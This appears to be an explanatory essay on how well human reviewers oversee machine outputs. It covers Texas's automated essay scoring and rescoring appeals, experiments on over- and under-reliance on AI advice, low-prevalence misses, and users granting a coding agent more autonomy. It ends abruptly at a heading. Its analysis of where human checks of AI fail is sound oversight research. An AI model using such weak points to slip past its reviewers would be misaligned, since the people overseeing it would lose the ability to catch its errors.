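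This route finds borderline answers, but it can miss an essay that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence, perhaps a memorised one full of polished sentences. The confidence model was also trained on whether the engine's scores matched human scores, so it counts an error that people share with the engine as a success.

One of the rules for routing unusual responses flags answers with many words that were absent from the engine's training data. Expert raters gave zeros to between 97 and 100 per cent of these answers, and Cambium suggested that people might not need to read them in future. That would save work, but some children would lose a little credit. Experts gave some credit for ideas to about 3 per cent, or more than 50, of the 1,868 third-grade essays that this rule flagged.

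Another rule flags odd scores, such as a high score for a very short essay. The experts used the whole scale when scoring these essays, so their reading clearly affected the scores. But such rules only catch the kinds of oddity somebody anticipated.

Only the random sample can show how often the engine and people differ on unflagged responses. If people read only the flagged responses, a fault in how the engine scores the others could continue for years without appearing in the records. The sample included between about 30,000 and 47,000 responses per question, enough to measure agreement to within roughly half a percentage point.

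However, the random sample excludes responses that software automatically scores as zero: blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mainly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that mostly copy the reading passage or the question. These made up about 10 per cent of all essays and nearly 16 per cent of third-grade essays. The sample is a tenth of the remaining 90 per cent, or 9.0 per cent of all essays. Most of the automatic zeros are probably right, but there are no blind human scores to confirm it.

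### What happens after the first reading

For short answers, a second person reads a quarter of the responses that reach human raters. If the two scores differ at all, an expert decides. Normally, only one person reads the other three-quarters.

Two people score every essay that goes to human raters, and their scores are added together. If one gives 2 for ideas and the other gives 3, the student gets 5 out of 6. If their scores differ by more than a point, such as 1 and 3, an expert scores the essay for ideas and that score is doubled, so an expert score of 2 would give the student 4. Supervisors also reread a small share of responses, and their scores replace the earlier ones.

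These rules compare human raters' scores only with those of other human raters. Unlike the GRE's check-score rule, they don't require another reading when the rater and the engine differ widely. If a rater misreads a short answer and nobody rereads it, the mistake remains even if the engine's score was right. Software could compare the two scores after the rater finished, as the GRE's did, so the rater would still score without seeing the engine's score.

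### How closely people and the engine agreed

The table shows exact agreement as a simple average of the published figures for each type of question. For essays, it uses individual raters' scores for ideas and conventions before they were added up.

| | Random sample: two people | Random sample: person and engine | Low confidence: two people | Low confidence: person and engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
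| Short answers, one point | 93.9% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Short answers, two points | 75.8% | 78.5% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
| Essays | 66.5% | 68.5% | 54.9% | 53.8% |

In the random sample, the engine's scores matched human scores slightly more often than human raters' scores matched each other. The raters couldn't see the engine's scores, so copying can't explain this result.

The comparison slightly favors the engine. The study compared the engine's short-answer scores with the final human scores, some of which experts had corrected, whereas the human figures come from comparing two single readings.

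Agreement between the engine and human scorers fell in the low-confidence group, as it should if the confidence model works. On two-point answers, it fell by 18 percentage points, while agreement between two human scorers fell by about 6. The drop between human scorers suggests that many of these answers are hard for anyone to score. Sending them to a person replaces a doubtful machine score with a human score that another person would quite often dispute.

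The engine's scores for low-confidence essays also bunched towards the middle. In fourth grade, its scores for ideas averaged 2.52 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.08, while the human scores, given blind, averaged 2.09 with a standard deviation of 1.43. If the human scores were right, raters who saw the engine's scores and gave them a weight of 0.4 would have scored the essays about 0.17 points too high on average. Visible scores would therefore have pulled raters towards the engine on essays that Texas sent to people because the engine's scores were unreliable.

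#### The responses that nothing flagged

The figures also allow a rough estimate for the short answers that only the engine scored. Leaving aside the random sample and the automatic zeros, about 18.5 per cent of short answers had low confidence. In a random sample, the share should be about the same. Across all short answers, the engine matched people 87.1 per cent of the time in the random sample and 72.5 per cent of the time in the low-confidence group. To produce the overall figure, agreement on the remaining answers must have been about 90 per cent:

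0.185 × 72.5 + 0.815 × 90.4 ≈ 87.1

Texas left more than 4.5 million short answers to the engine, not counting automatic zeros. A person would have given a different score to about 10 per cent of them, or more than 400,000. These differences aren't necessarily engine errors, since the same calculation implies that two people would have disagreed on about 14 per cent of the answers.

The random sample can also help find bias against particular groups of students. The study compared the engine's average scores with the human raters' for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, poorer students and students still learning English. For each type of question, the two averages were within 0.05 standard deviations of each other in every group. The difference was much larger for e-rater on GRE essays from China, where it reached 0.60. But blind scoring can't reveal a bias that the raters share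 with the engine.

### Retraining the engine on human scores

Texas uses the human scores to improve the engine as well as to check it. Developers first trained it on answers from earlier trials of the questions. The spring 2024 tests ran from 7 to 19 April, and a few days later Cambium retrained the engine on some of the first human scores from the random sample. The new version then scored every response again, and any newly flagged responses went to a person.

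This makes the engine better suited to how students wrote that spring, but it also means that any distortion in the human scores will distort the engine. Suppose the engine gives a 4 to a type of essay that deserves a 3, and raters who score blind give it a 3 on average. The table shows what retraining would do if raters scored blind, and if they saw the engine's score and gave it a weight of 0.4.

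| | Raters score blind | Raters see the engine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's score before retraining | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average human score used for retraining | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Engine's score after retraining | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Average gap between those human scores and the new engine's | 0 | 0 |
| Real error after retraining | 0 | 0.4 |

When reviewers can see the engine's scores, the engine's error enters their own scores, which are then used to train the engine. The programme would then find no average gap between the human and engine scores and could reasonably conclude that it had fixed the fault, when it had removed only 60 per cent of it.

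Another round of retraining would cut the error to 0.16 points, so a single old fault would gradually fade. But students' writing changes, which can expose new faults. If each year's essays added another point of error before retraining, the error remaining after each retraining would settle at about 0.67 points. Retraining would remove all of the error each time if raters were blind to the engine's scores, and none of it if they copied those scores (a weight of 1).

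The Texas design prevents this loop because reviewers don't receive the engine's score with the response. The study's reasons for keeping human and machine scoring separate are independent comparison and retraining. However, the choice of training responses can also cause problems.

The retraining data came mostly from responses on which two raters had agreed, so the engine learned mainly from clear cases. This also made agreement between raters look unrealistically high in the portion Cambium held back for testing. For a fairer test, the study included the full random sample as well. On one tenth-grade question, the engine failed the agreement standard on the held-back data but passed on the full sample.

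Even the full sample included responses used to retrain and test the engine. These made up 29 per cent of the sample's short answers and 17 per cent of its essays, so agreement on completely new responses may be slightly lower than the published figures. Cambium could check by recalculating agreement without the reused responses.

The spring 2024 study appears to be the latest of its kind, so outsiders have had to judge the system's performance in 2025 and 2026 mainly by what happens when schools complain.

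### What requested rescores can show

A school district can ask, for itself or for a parent, to have a person rescore a written answer. Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 if the score does not improve. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 rescoring requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

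The rescoring figures don't give an error rate, because districts chose which tests to submit and nobody rescored the other 98 per cent. Critics can point out that about 21 per cent of the requests in 2026 led to a higher score. The agency can answer that few scores changed overall. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that more than 3.2 million students took the tests and that scores changed on fewer than 0.5 per cent of written answers.

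Districts risk a $50 fee when they appeal a score, so they have good reason to choose tests that look unfairly marked or fall just short of a pass. Low scores also tend to rise on a second reading, while top scores tend to fall. The share of successful requests fell from about 28 per cent in July 2025, when the agency was still working through them, to 21 per cent in 2026. We would expect such a drop if districts appealed their strongest cases first.

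A review can raise a score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human raters gave different total scores for ideas on about 46 per cent of essays, but their averages were almost the same. People must therefore have scored roughly a fifth of the essays higher than the engine did, and about as many lower. If Texas had rescored those essays under the appeal rules, it would have announced thousands of increases and no decreases. A 21 per cent success rate on appeal is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the engine.

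#### Scores that people gave first

Menchaca reports that, of the scores that rose on appeal in 2026, the engine had originally given 58 per cent and people 42 per cent. In spring 2024 people scored only 28 per cent of responses. If they scored a similar share in 2026, human scores were nearly twice as likely as engine scores to rise.

The engine's mistakes can't explain all the increases. But the engine isn't necessarily twice as accurate as people, because people score the low-confidence answers, on which even two people often disagree. The published figures also don't show how many of the requests concerned human scores. If districts appealed human scores more often, more of them would rise even if both kinds of score were equally accurate.

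#### The third-grade results

The results for third grade in 2025 are harder to dismiss. About 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that Texas districts submitted came back with higher scores, compared with 28 per cent across all grades. Dallas submitted roughly 450, and 85 per cent of them received higher scores. In nearly 40 per cent of cases the increase was at least four points on a ten-point scale.

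Ordinary disagreement doesn't easily explain changes that large. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's scores for ideas differed from human scores by more than one point on only about 7 per cent of third-grade essays. The share was similar for conventions. Dallas no doubt chose its cases well, but something may also have gone wrong in the original scoring.

The fault could have been in the engine, the human scoring or the automatic zeros. A score could easily rise four points when a person overturned an automatic zero, and third-graders were the most likely to get those zeros in 2024. There is no public evidence that this happened in 2025, but it is a serious possibility that should be checked separately because the random sample leaves those essays out. If the engine was at fault on ordinary essays, the blind scores from the 2025 random sample should show it. The agency could help identify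 the cause by publishing those blind scores and reporting whether the engine or a person originally scored each test whose score rose.

#### Do rescorers see the original score?

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that people do the rescoring, but neither it nor the agency's appeal instructions specify whether they can see the original score. The record is harder to interpret without knowing this. Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10 and first received a 3. If the rescorer saw the 3 and gave it a weight of two-thirds, as the British examiners did with a colleague's mark, the new score would average 4. The student would win the appeal but regain only one of the three missing points.

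Knowing that a response is under appeal could push a rescorer the other way. A rescorer who knows that the district has risked a fee, and that only an increase will count, may look for reasons to add a point. Texas could avoid both effects by mixing appealed responses into raters' ordinary work without identifying them as appeals or showing their first scores.

### The dispute over the engine

Complaints began when the engine was first used in December 2023 and zeros on written answers became more common. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the Lewisville district's superintendent couldn't tell whether the question or the engine had caused the increase. The agency replied that the redesigned tests now allowed a zero for an answer without coherent structure or evidence, and that most students tested in December were retaking the tests after a low score. The second explanation fits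 Lewisville poorly, because some of its students take the test for the first time in December.

The rise in zeros from the previous December could have come from the new scoring rules, the engine, or both. A study of the spring 2023 tests is better evidence because the engine scored the same answers that people had already scored, so differences between students or scoring rules could not affect the result. ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for Texas schools, reports in *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* that the engine met the agency's standards.

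A group of districts sued the state's education commissioner, partly over the engine, and lost on appeal in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (Fifteenth Court of Appeals, 2025). The chief justice reasoned that a rescore can show whether a person and the engine agreed, but not necessarily which was right, in a passage quoted by the Longview News-Journal. That is correct for a single essay. But if blind human scores were consistently higher than the engine's over thousands of randomly chosen essays, that would show the engine wasn't applying the raters' standard, which its developers trained it to apply.

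Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, saw a pattern in the appeals, since 35 per cent of the district's rescores in 2025 led to higher scores, compared with about 43 per cent the year before. The agency told another superintendent that districts usually appeal only scores that are reasonably likely to change, and that the scoring of writing inherently varies. Both points are sound, but they don't explain why third grade differed so much from the other grades.

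The agency also defends the engine on cost. It estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. That is between $2 and $3 for each of the roughly 7 million responses that only software scored in 2024. A much larger blind sample would therefore be expensive, but the agency could publish the results of the existing one at very little cost.

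David DeMatthews, who studies educational leadership at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle in 2026 that the rescores were not decisive evidence against the engine, but he worried about monitoring over time, saying "People stop checking." The agency replied that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected responses if the engine fails to reproduce human scoring well enough.

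Blind scoring partly addresses DeMatthews's concern, because raters can't approve a machine score they can't see. Raters can still become careless. Managers can also reduce the number of responses that people read or stop acting on the results, and an outside evaluator would help with that. The Texas Legislature (2025) considered a bill that would have required an organisation independent of the agency and the developer to certify the scoring method.

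Texas has instead added a fourth way for an essay to reach a human scorer. House Bill 8 requires the state to rescore some reading tests by hand from the 2027–28 school year, and the state began doing so in December 2025 (Texas Education Agency, 2026). An essay now goes automatically to a person for rescoring when the student is within one point of the next performance level. This directs human effort to the cases where a small error matters most to the student, and it doesn't depend on a district's willingness to risk the fee.

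But the rule gives another reading to students who fall a point short through bad luck without rechecking those who just pass through good luck, so more students will pass even if the original scoring was unbiased. Texas may consider this fair to students, but it makes the automatic rescores a poor measure of the engine's accuracy. A rescorer who knows why an essay was sent back also knows that one more point would change the result.

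## When do reviewers trust the machine too little?

The British examiners and Greek teachers moved towards marks they could see, but a reviewer can move towards a machine's answer and still not go far enough. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing that it can make mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term under-reliance for rejecting correct AI advice. A reviewer who often does this may look independent while making the results worse.

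### Radiologists with a better machine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, and whether they saw an AI model's estimate of how likely each abnormality was.

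Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then again with them. Few of these abnormalities have a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

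The AI matched the specialists better than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their own estimates were about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but on average they were no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, cut their average error by 4 per cent.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when the AI was uncertain. Simple distrust doesn't explain this well, because the researchers had shown the radiologists evidence of the AI's performance and 50 examples of its output, and only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

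To find out what went wrong, the researchers modelled how each radiologist combined the two sources of information:

log-odds of the final estimate = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds of own estimate

The AI's evidence is also on a log scale. Someone who combines the two correctly has b = d = 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight.

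But giving the AI's prediction too little weight can't explain why some readings got worse, because someone who moves too little toward the right answer still ends up closer to it. The researchers concluded that the radiologists also made the mistake of treating the prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 20 per cent of patients have an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients who have the abnormality as in patients who don't. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or a 43 per cent chance.

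The AI has detected the same faint shadow on the same X-ray and also reports 43 per cent. If the shadow is all it found, its prediction adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 43 per cent. A radiologist who treats the prediction as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by three again, giving 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. With the weights from the experiment, the estimate would rise only to about 51 per cent, so giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from counting the shadow twice.

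Double counting can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose the shadow is so clear that the radiologist puts the chance at 80 per cent. An AI that detected the same shadow should also have reported a high figure, so a prediction of 43 per cent should make the radiologist less confident. But a radiologist who compares the 43 per cent only with the 20 per cent base rate will become more confident.

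The researchers used their model to group the radiologists' assessments by how double counting would affect them. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's estimate and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted effect of double counting | Share of assessments | Change in error when the AI was visible |
|---|---|---|
| A step in the right direction that isn't too large | 25.1% | −0.095 |
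| A step in the right direction that may be too large | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| A step in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, so the average barely moved. The researchers did not preregister this modelling and compared only a few models. Still, the harm from uncertain predictions appears in the raw results, and the alternative models they tested could not reproduce it.

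Essay raters could easily make the same mistake, because their scores and the engine's are based on the same text. A rater who likes an essay's polished language and then sees a high machine score may take that score as a second opinion, although the same polish may have raised it. Interviewed for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring suggested training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using.

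### Fact-checkers who did less work and still overrode the AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran a similar test with members of the public. In the main stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned more for accurate answers and learned the right answer after each statement.

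Overall, they were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as if they had simply followed the AI (73.3 per cent). The table shows estimated accuracy at three levels of AI confidence.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who saw it | Following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People's own judgment helped when the AI's confidence was low, but they would have done better to copy its predictions when its confidence was high. Unlike the radiologists, they benefited from the AI overall. In a later stage, their accuracy was 72.3 per cent with its predictions and 68.9 per cent without them.

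The fact-checkers also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50 per cent likely to be true. This difference was a response to individual predictions, not a decline over months.

People can put in less effort because of the AI and still overrule it, since effort determines how much evidence they gather and overconfidence affects how much weight they give it. In the fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, so they treated what they had found as much stronger than it was.

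Suppose half of all statements are true, and the AI gives one of them a 90 per cent chance, or odds of 9 to 1. A person who would have searched for 50 seconds if the AI had been unsure now stops after 30. They have found modest evidence that the statement is false, worth odds of 4 to 1 against it. Combining the two correctly gives 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 to 1 in favour, or a 69 per cent chance that the statement is true. With the weights from the experiment, the odds become:

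9^0.8 ÷ 4^1.6 ≈ 0.63

That is a 39 per cent chance, so the person answers "false". They did a hurried check and trusted it too much. Their time log would make it look as if they had started to defer to the AI, although their answer would look like independent judgment.

Overconfidence lowered the fact-checkers' accuracy more than giving the AI too little weight or putting in less effort did. The researchers estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight on the AI would add only 0.1. Reduced effort made people's own evidence slightly worse, mainly on statements that the AI confidently rated false.

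The radiologists had the opposite problem. They gave their own evidence a weight close to 1 and the AI's evidence far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks and AI models also differed.

How well people judge their own accuracy may matter among professionals too. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the 227 radiologists' answers on 15 abnormalities and found that their average accuracy was 90.1 per cent without AI and 90.6 per cent with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that training people to judge their own accuracy would help them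 use AI.

Under-reliance does more harm as AI improves. In a 2026 revision of the fact-checking paper, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right on 86.4 per cent of a sample of the statements. They predicted that people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would be right only 83.0 per cent of the time, assuming that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. In that case, a human check on every statement would add more mistakes than it removed.

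### Tutors who overrode correct suggestions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online research panel. Participants judged whether tutors praised students effectively, for example by crediting a student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Each person judged 20 responses in each of several conditions, including one with no AI and one in which GPT-4 labelled each response correct or incorrect. The researchers chose the responses so that the AI was right on 16 of the 20.

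The tutors rejected correct labels 20.6 per cent of the time, and the non-tutors 13.4 per cent. But the tutors also accepted fewer wrong labels, 66.0 per cent against 75.5 per cent. For every 100 judgments, the tutors' rates work out as follows:

| | AI right (80) | AI wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor accepts | 63.5 correct answers kept | 13.2 errors missed |
| Tutor overrides | 16.5 correct answers lost | 6.8 errors caught |

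The tutors overrode the AI on about 23 of every 100 responses and were right to do so on about 7 of them, or 29 per cent of the time. Random overrides would have been right 20 per cent of the time, because the AI was wrong on 20 per cent of the responses, so the tutors had some ability to spot its errors. But on a yes-or-no question, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. The tutors' wrong overrides lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points and their right ones raised it by 6.8, so accuracy fell from the AI's 80 per cent to 70.3 per cent.

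To tell whether seeing the label changed anyone's judgment, we have to compare these figures with the answers people gave without AI. In the rows below where the label was hidden, an "override" is an answer that differed from the label the person would have seen.

| | Overrides per 100 | Errors caught | Correct answers lost | Share of overrides that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
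| Tutors, label hidden | 29.8 | 9.7 | 20.1 | 33% | 69.6% |
| Tutors, label visible | 23.3 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 29% | 70.3% |
| Non-tutors, label hidden | 27.1 | 9.3 | 17.8 | 34% | 71.4% |
| Non-tutors, label visible | 15.6 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 31% | 74.2% |

Both groups trusted the AI too little to match its accuracy, but they also became somewhat worse at catching its errors. The non-tutors caught barely half as many errors once they could see the label. They still became more accurate, because they gave up even more wrong answers of their own. An organisation that wants the most accurate results would prefer the non-tutors, while one that employs people to catch the AI's mistakes would prefer the tutors, although even they missed two-thirds of them.

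The tutors' doubtful expertise weakens the study as evidence about experts. The tutors were 18 to 29 years old, and without AI they were no more accurate than the non-tutors. The groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them. Each person saw only four AI errors per condition, and the AI was always right on the first five responses, which may have encouraged trust. Adding a written explanation of the AI's reasoning led people to reject fewer correct labels but accept more wrong ones, and did not significantly change their accuracy.

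### Whether overrides fall on the machine's errors

The share of overrides that were right was nearly the same in each row of the last table. People who saw the label overrode less often, but they were no better at choosing when to override. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. When participants received more detailed advice and explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent because they followed the AI more often. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, and their overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

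The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of judgment. Suppose a machine is wrong on 10 outputs in every 100. A reviewer who overrides 10 at random will on average catch one error and spoil nine correct answers. Another who overrides 10 might catch eight errors and spoil two correct answers. Frequent agreement doesn't show a loss of judgment either, since a careful reviewer will rarely need to override an accurate machine.

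Real overrides vary just as much in quality. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10 per cent beat it on accuracy and fairness. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are generally bad at deciding when to override an algorithm, but also cites an evaluation in which staff using a family-screening tool overrode many of the tool's errors.

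Outside experiments, researchers often struggle to tell whether the reviewer or the machine was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, and others accepted nearly all. Overall, the rejection rate fell from 30 per cent in the first year to 12 per cent by the second. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI or begun to defer to it.

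Follow-up scans provide only a partial answer. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54 per cent of the scans repeated within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Fewer than 4 per cent of patients had a repeat scan, and they were probably not typical.

Essay-scoring programmes can do better by using seeded responses, which are essays that experts have already scored. They need to include enough essays that the engine scores wrongly, and to measure how far the rater's score is from the experts' score instead of just counting overrides. If experts give an essay a 3, the engine gives it a 4 and the rater changes that to a 2, the rater was right to reject the engine's score, but the new score is still one point off.

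## Does checking get worse the longer people do it?

Someone who checks machine scores for a living may see tens of thousands of them, but most experiments on visible machine output are much shorter. The Greek teachers each marked one exercise, and the tutors judged 20 responses in each condition. To measure the effect of routine, an essay programme could follow raters from before they first see machine scores until a year or two afterwards, and compare them with raters who keep scoring blind. The GRE experiment with visible scores didn't do this, and the studies that followed raters for several years measured ordinary drift. The best available evidence therefore comes from other kinds of checking, such as reading mammograms and approving the actions of AI agents.

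Checking could get worse because errors are so rare that attention slips, because reviewers learn that the machine is usually right, or because they lose the skill of making the judgment themselves. In each case a reviewer would catch fewer errors, but the causes predict different results when conditions change:

| Cause | If errors become more common | If an unfamiliar machine replaces the old one | If the reviewer works with no machine |
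|---|---|---|---|
| Rare errors | Catches a larger share | Little change if errors stay as rare | As accurate as before |
| Learned trust | Catches more after noticing some failures | Catches a larger share | As accurate as before |
| Lost skill | Little change | Little change | Less accurate than before |

Retraining might restore a lost skill, for example, but it would do little for a reviewer who is bored.

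### Looking for errors that are rarely there

People often miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, who had people search images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, people missed 30 per cent of the targets, up from 7 per cent.

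*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these included, only about 1 per cent of the mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

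The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30 per cent) in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint for an expert to see.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and a false alarm there didn't send a real patient for more tests. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They add that a cleaner comparison is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

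#### Stricter standards or wandering minds

People can miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they now want stronger evidence before they report one. Psychologists call the ability to tell them apart sensitivity, and measure it like this:

sensitivity = z(share of cancers caught) − z(share of healthy cases flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. In the clinic, the radiologists caught 70 per cent of the cancers and flagged 20 per cent of the healthy cases, which gives 0.52 − (−0.84), or about 1.37. In the laboratory, they caught 88 per cent and flagged 27 per cent, which gives 1.79. If they had only become more willing to report a cancer, catching 88 per cent would have meant flagging about 42 per cent of the healthy cases. They therefore seem to have been better at telling cancers from healthy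 cases in the laboratory, as well as more willing to report a cancer, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be confident.

The change in strictness is much clearer across many experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

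Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the searches for some participants and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the T's rarity.

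This evidence comes from one very dull task, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to let their minds wander. But mind-wandering could plausibly affect any reviewer who sees long runs of correct output. It may cause a reviewer to miss an obvious mistake, whereas a reviewer who has only become stricter about what counts as an error still reads every essay and lets doubtful scores stand.

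#### One error in 200 outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 120 machine outputs a day, or 600 in a five-day week, and one in 200 is wrong. Screening mammograms show cancer at about the same rate, according to *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. The reviewer will encounter an average of three errors a week, and none on 55 per cent of days. Someone who approved everything unread would be right on an average of 597 of the 600.

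If the reviewer misses 30 per cent of the errors, as the radiologists did in the clinic, about one error a week gets through, and the reviewer will rarely hear about it. If a supervisor rereads 5 per cent of the outputs and catches every mistake in them, the supervisor will find one of the reviewer's misses about every 22 weeks. In 86 per cent of weeks, the supervisor's sample won't contain a single machine error, so it can't show whether the reviewer was careful or careless.

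Reviewers see any particular kind of error even less often. If one error in ten is a high score for a memorised essay, for example, the reviewer sees that kind about once every three weeks. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that detection fell with the logarithm of a target's frequency, to very low levels for the rarest items. Phone-game players have less reason to be careful than professional reviewers, but the pattern suggests that reviewers may catch a much smaller share of unusual errors than their overall catch rate implies.

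The experiments suggest that a lack of feedback does not explain these misses. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every answer whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Laboratory studies that give constant feedback may therefore overstate how much rarity affects a reviewer who gets almost no feedback.

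The opposite problem is also possible. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. When one category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out. Deciding whether an essay's 4 should have been a 3 is arguably closer to sorting than to searching for a hidden object. A reviewer who rarely sees a bad score might therefore start overriding reasonable ones, and other people would be likely to mistake this for vigilance.

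Rare errors can reduce a reviewer's attention within hours, so rarity alone doesn't predict that the reviewer will keep getting worse for years. However, checking may get worse over the years if the machine improves and errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer checks 600 outputs a week, and misses 15 per cent of errors when the machine is wrong on one output in 20 but 30 per cent when it is wrong on one in 200. The share of errors missed doubles, but the number missed falls from 4.5 a week to 0.9 because the machine makes far fewer errors.

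### Trust that grows with experience

A reviewer who has seen a machine get hundreds of outputs right has good reason to trust it more. For example, a reviewer might start out expecting one error in ten, and hold that belief about as firmly as if they had already seen one mistake in ten outputs. After another 190 outputs without a mistake, their estimate falls to one in 200, which is the right level of trust if that is the machine's real error rate.

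Reviewers can count only the errors they notice. If the machine is wrong on one output in 200 and reviewers notice 70 per cent of the errors, it will seem to be wrong on about one in 286. If they start to skim and notice only 20 per cent, it will seem to be wrong on one in 1,000. Careless checking therefore makes the machine look more reliable, which seems to justify checking even less.

Some of the best data on this comes from AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and often record whether the user approved each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could let it proceed without asking. According to Anthropic figures from February 2026, reported by the AI news site The Decoder, new users let it run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience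 did so in over 40 per cent.

Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual rise as users steadily gaining trust in the agent. It also notes that part of the rise may come from users who prefer to give the agent more independence and change the default settings as they learn what it can do. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up on it.

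#### Whether approval gave way to another kind of check

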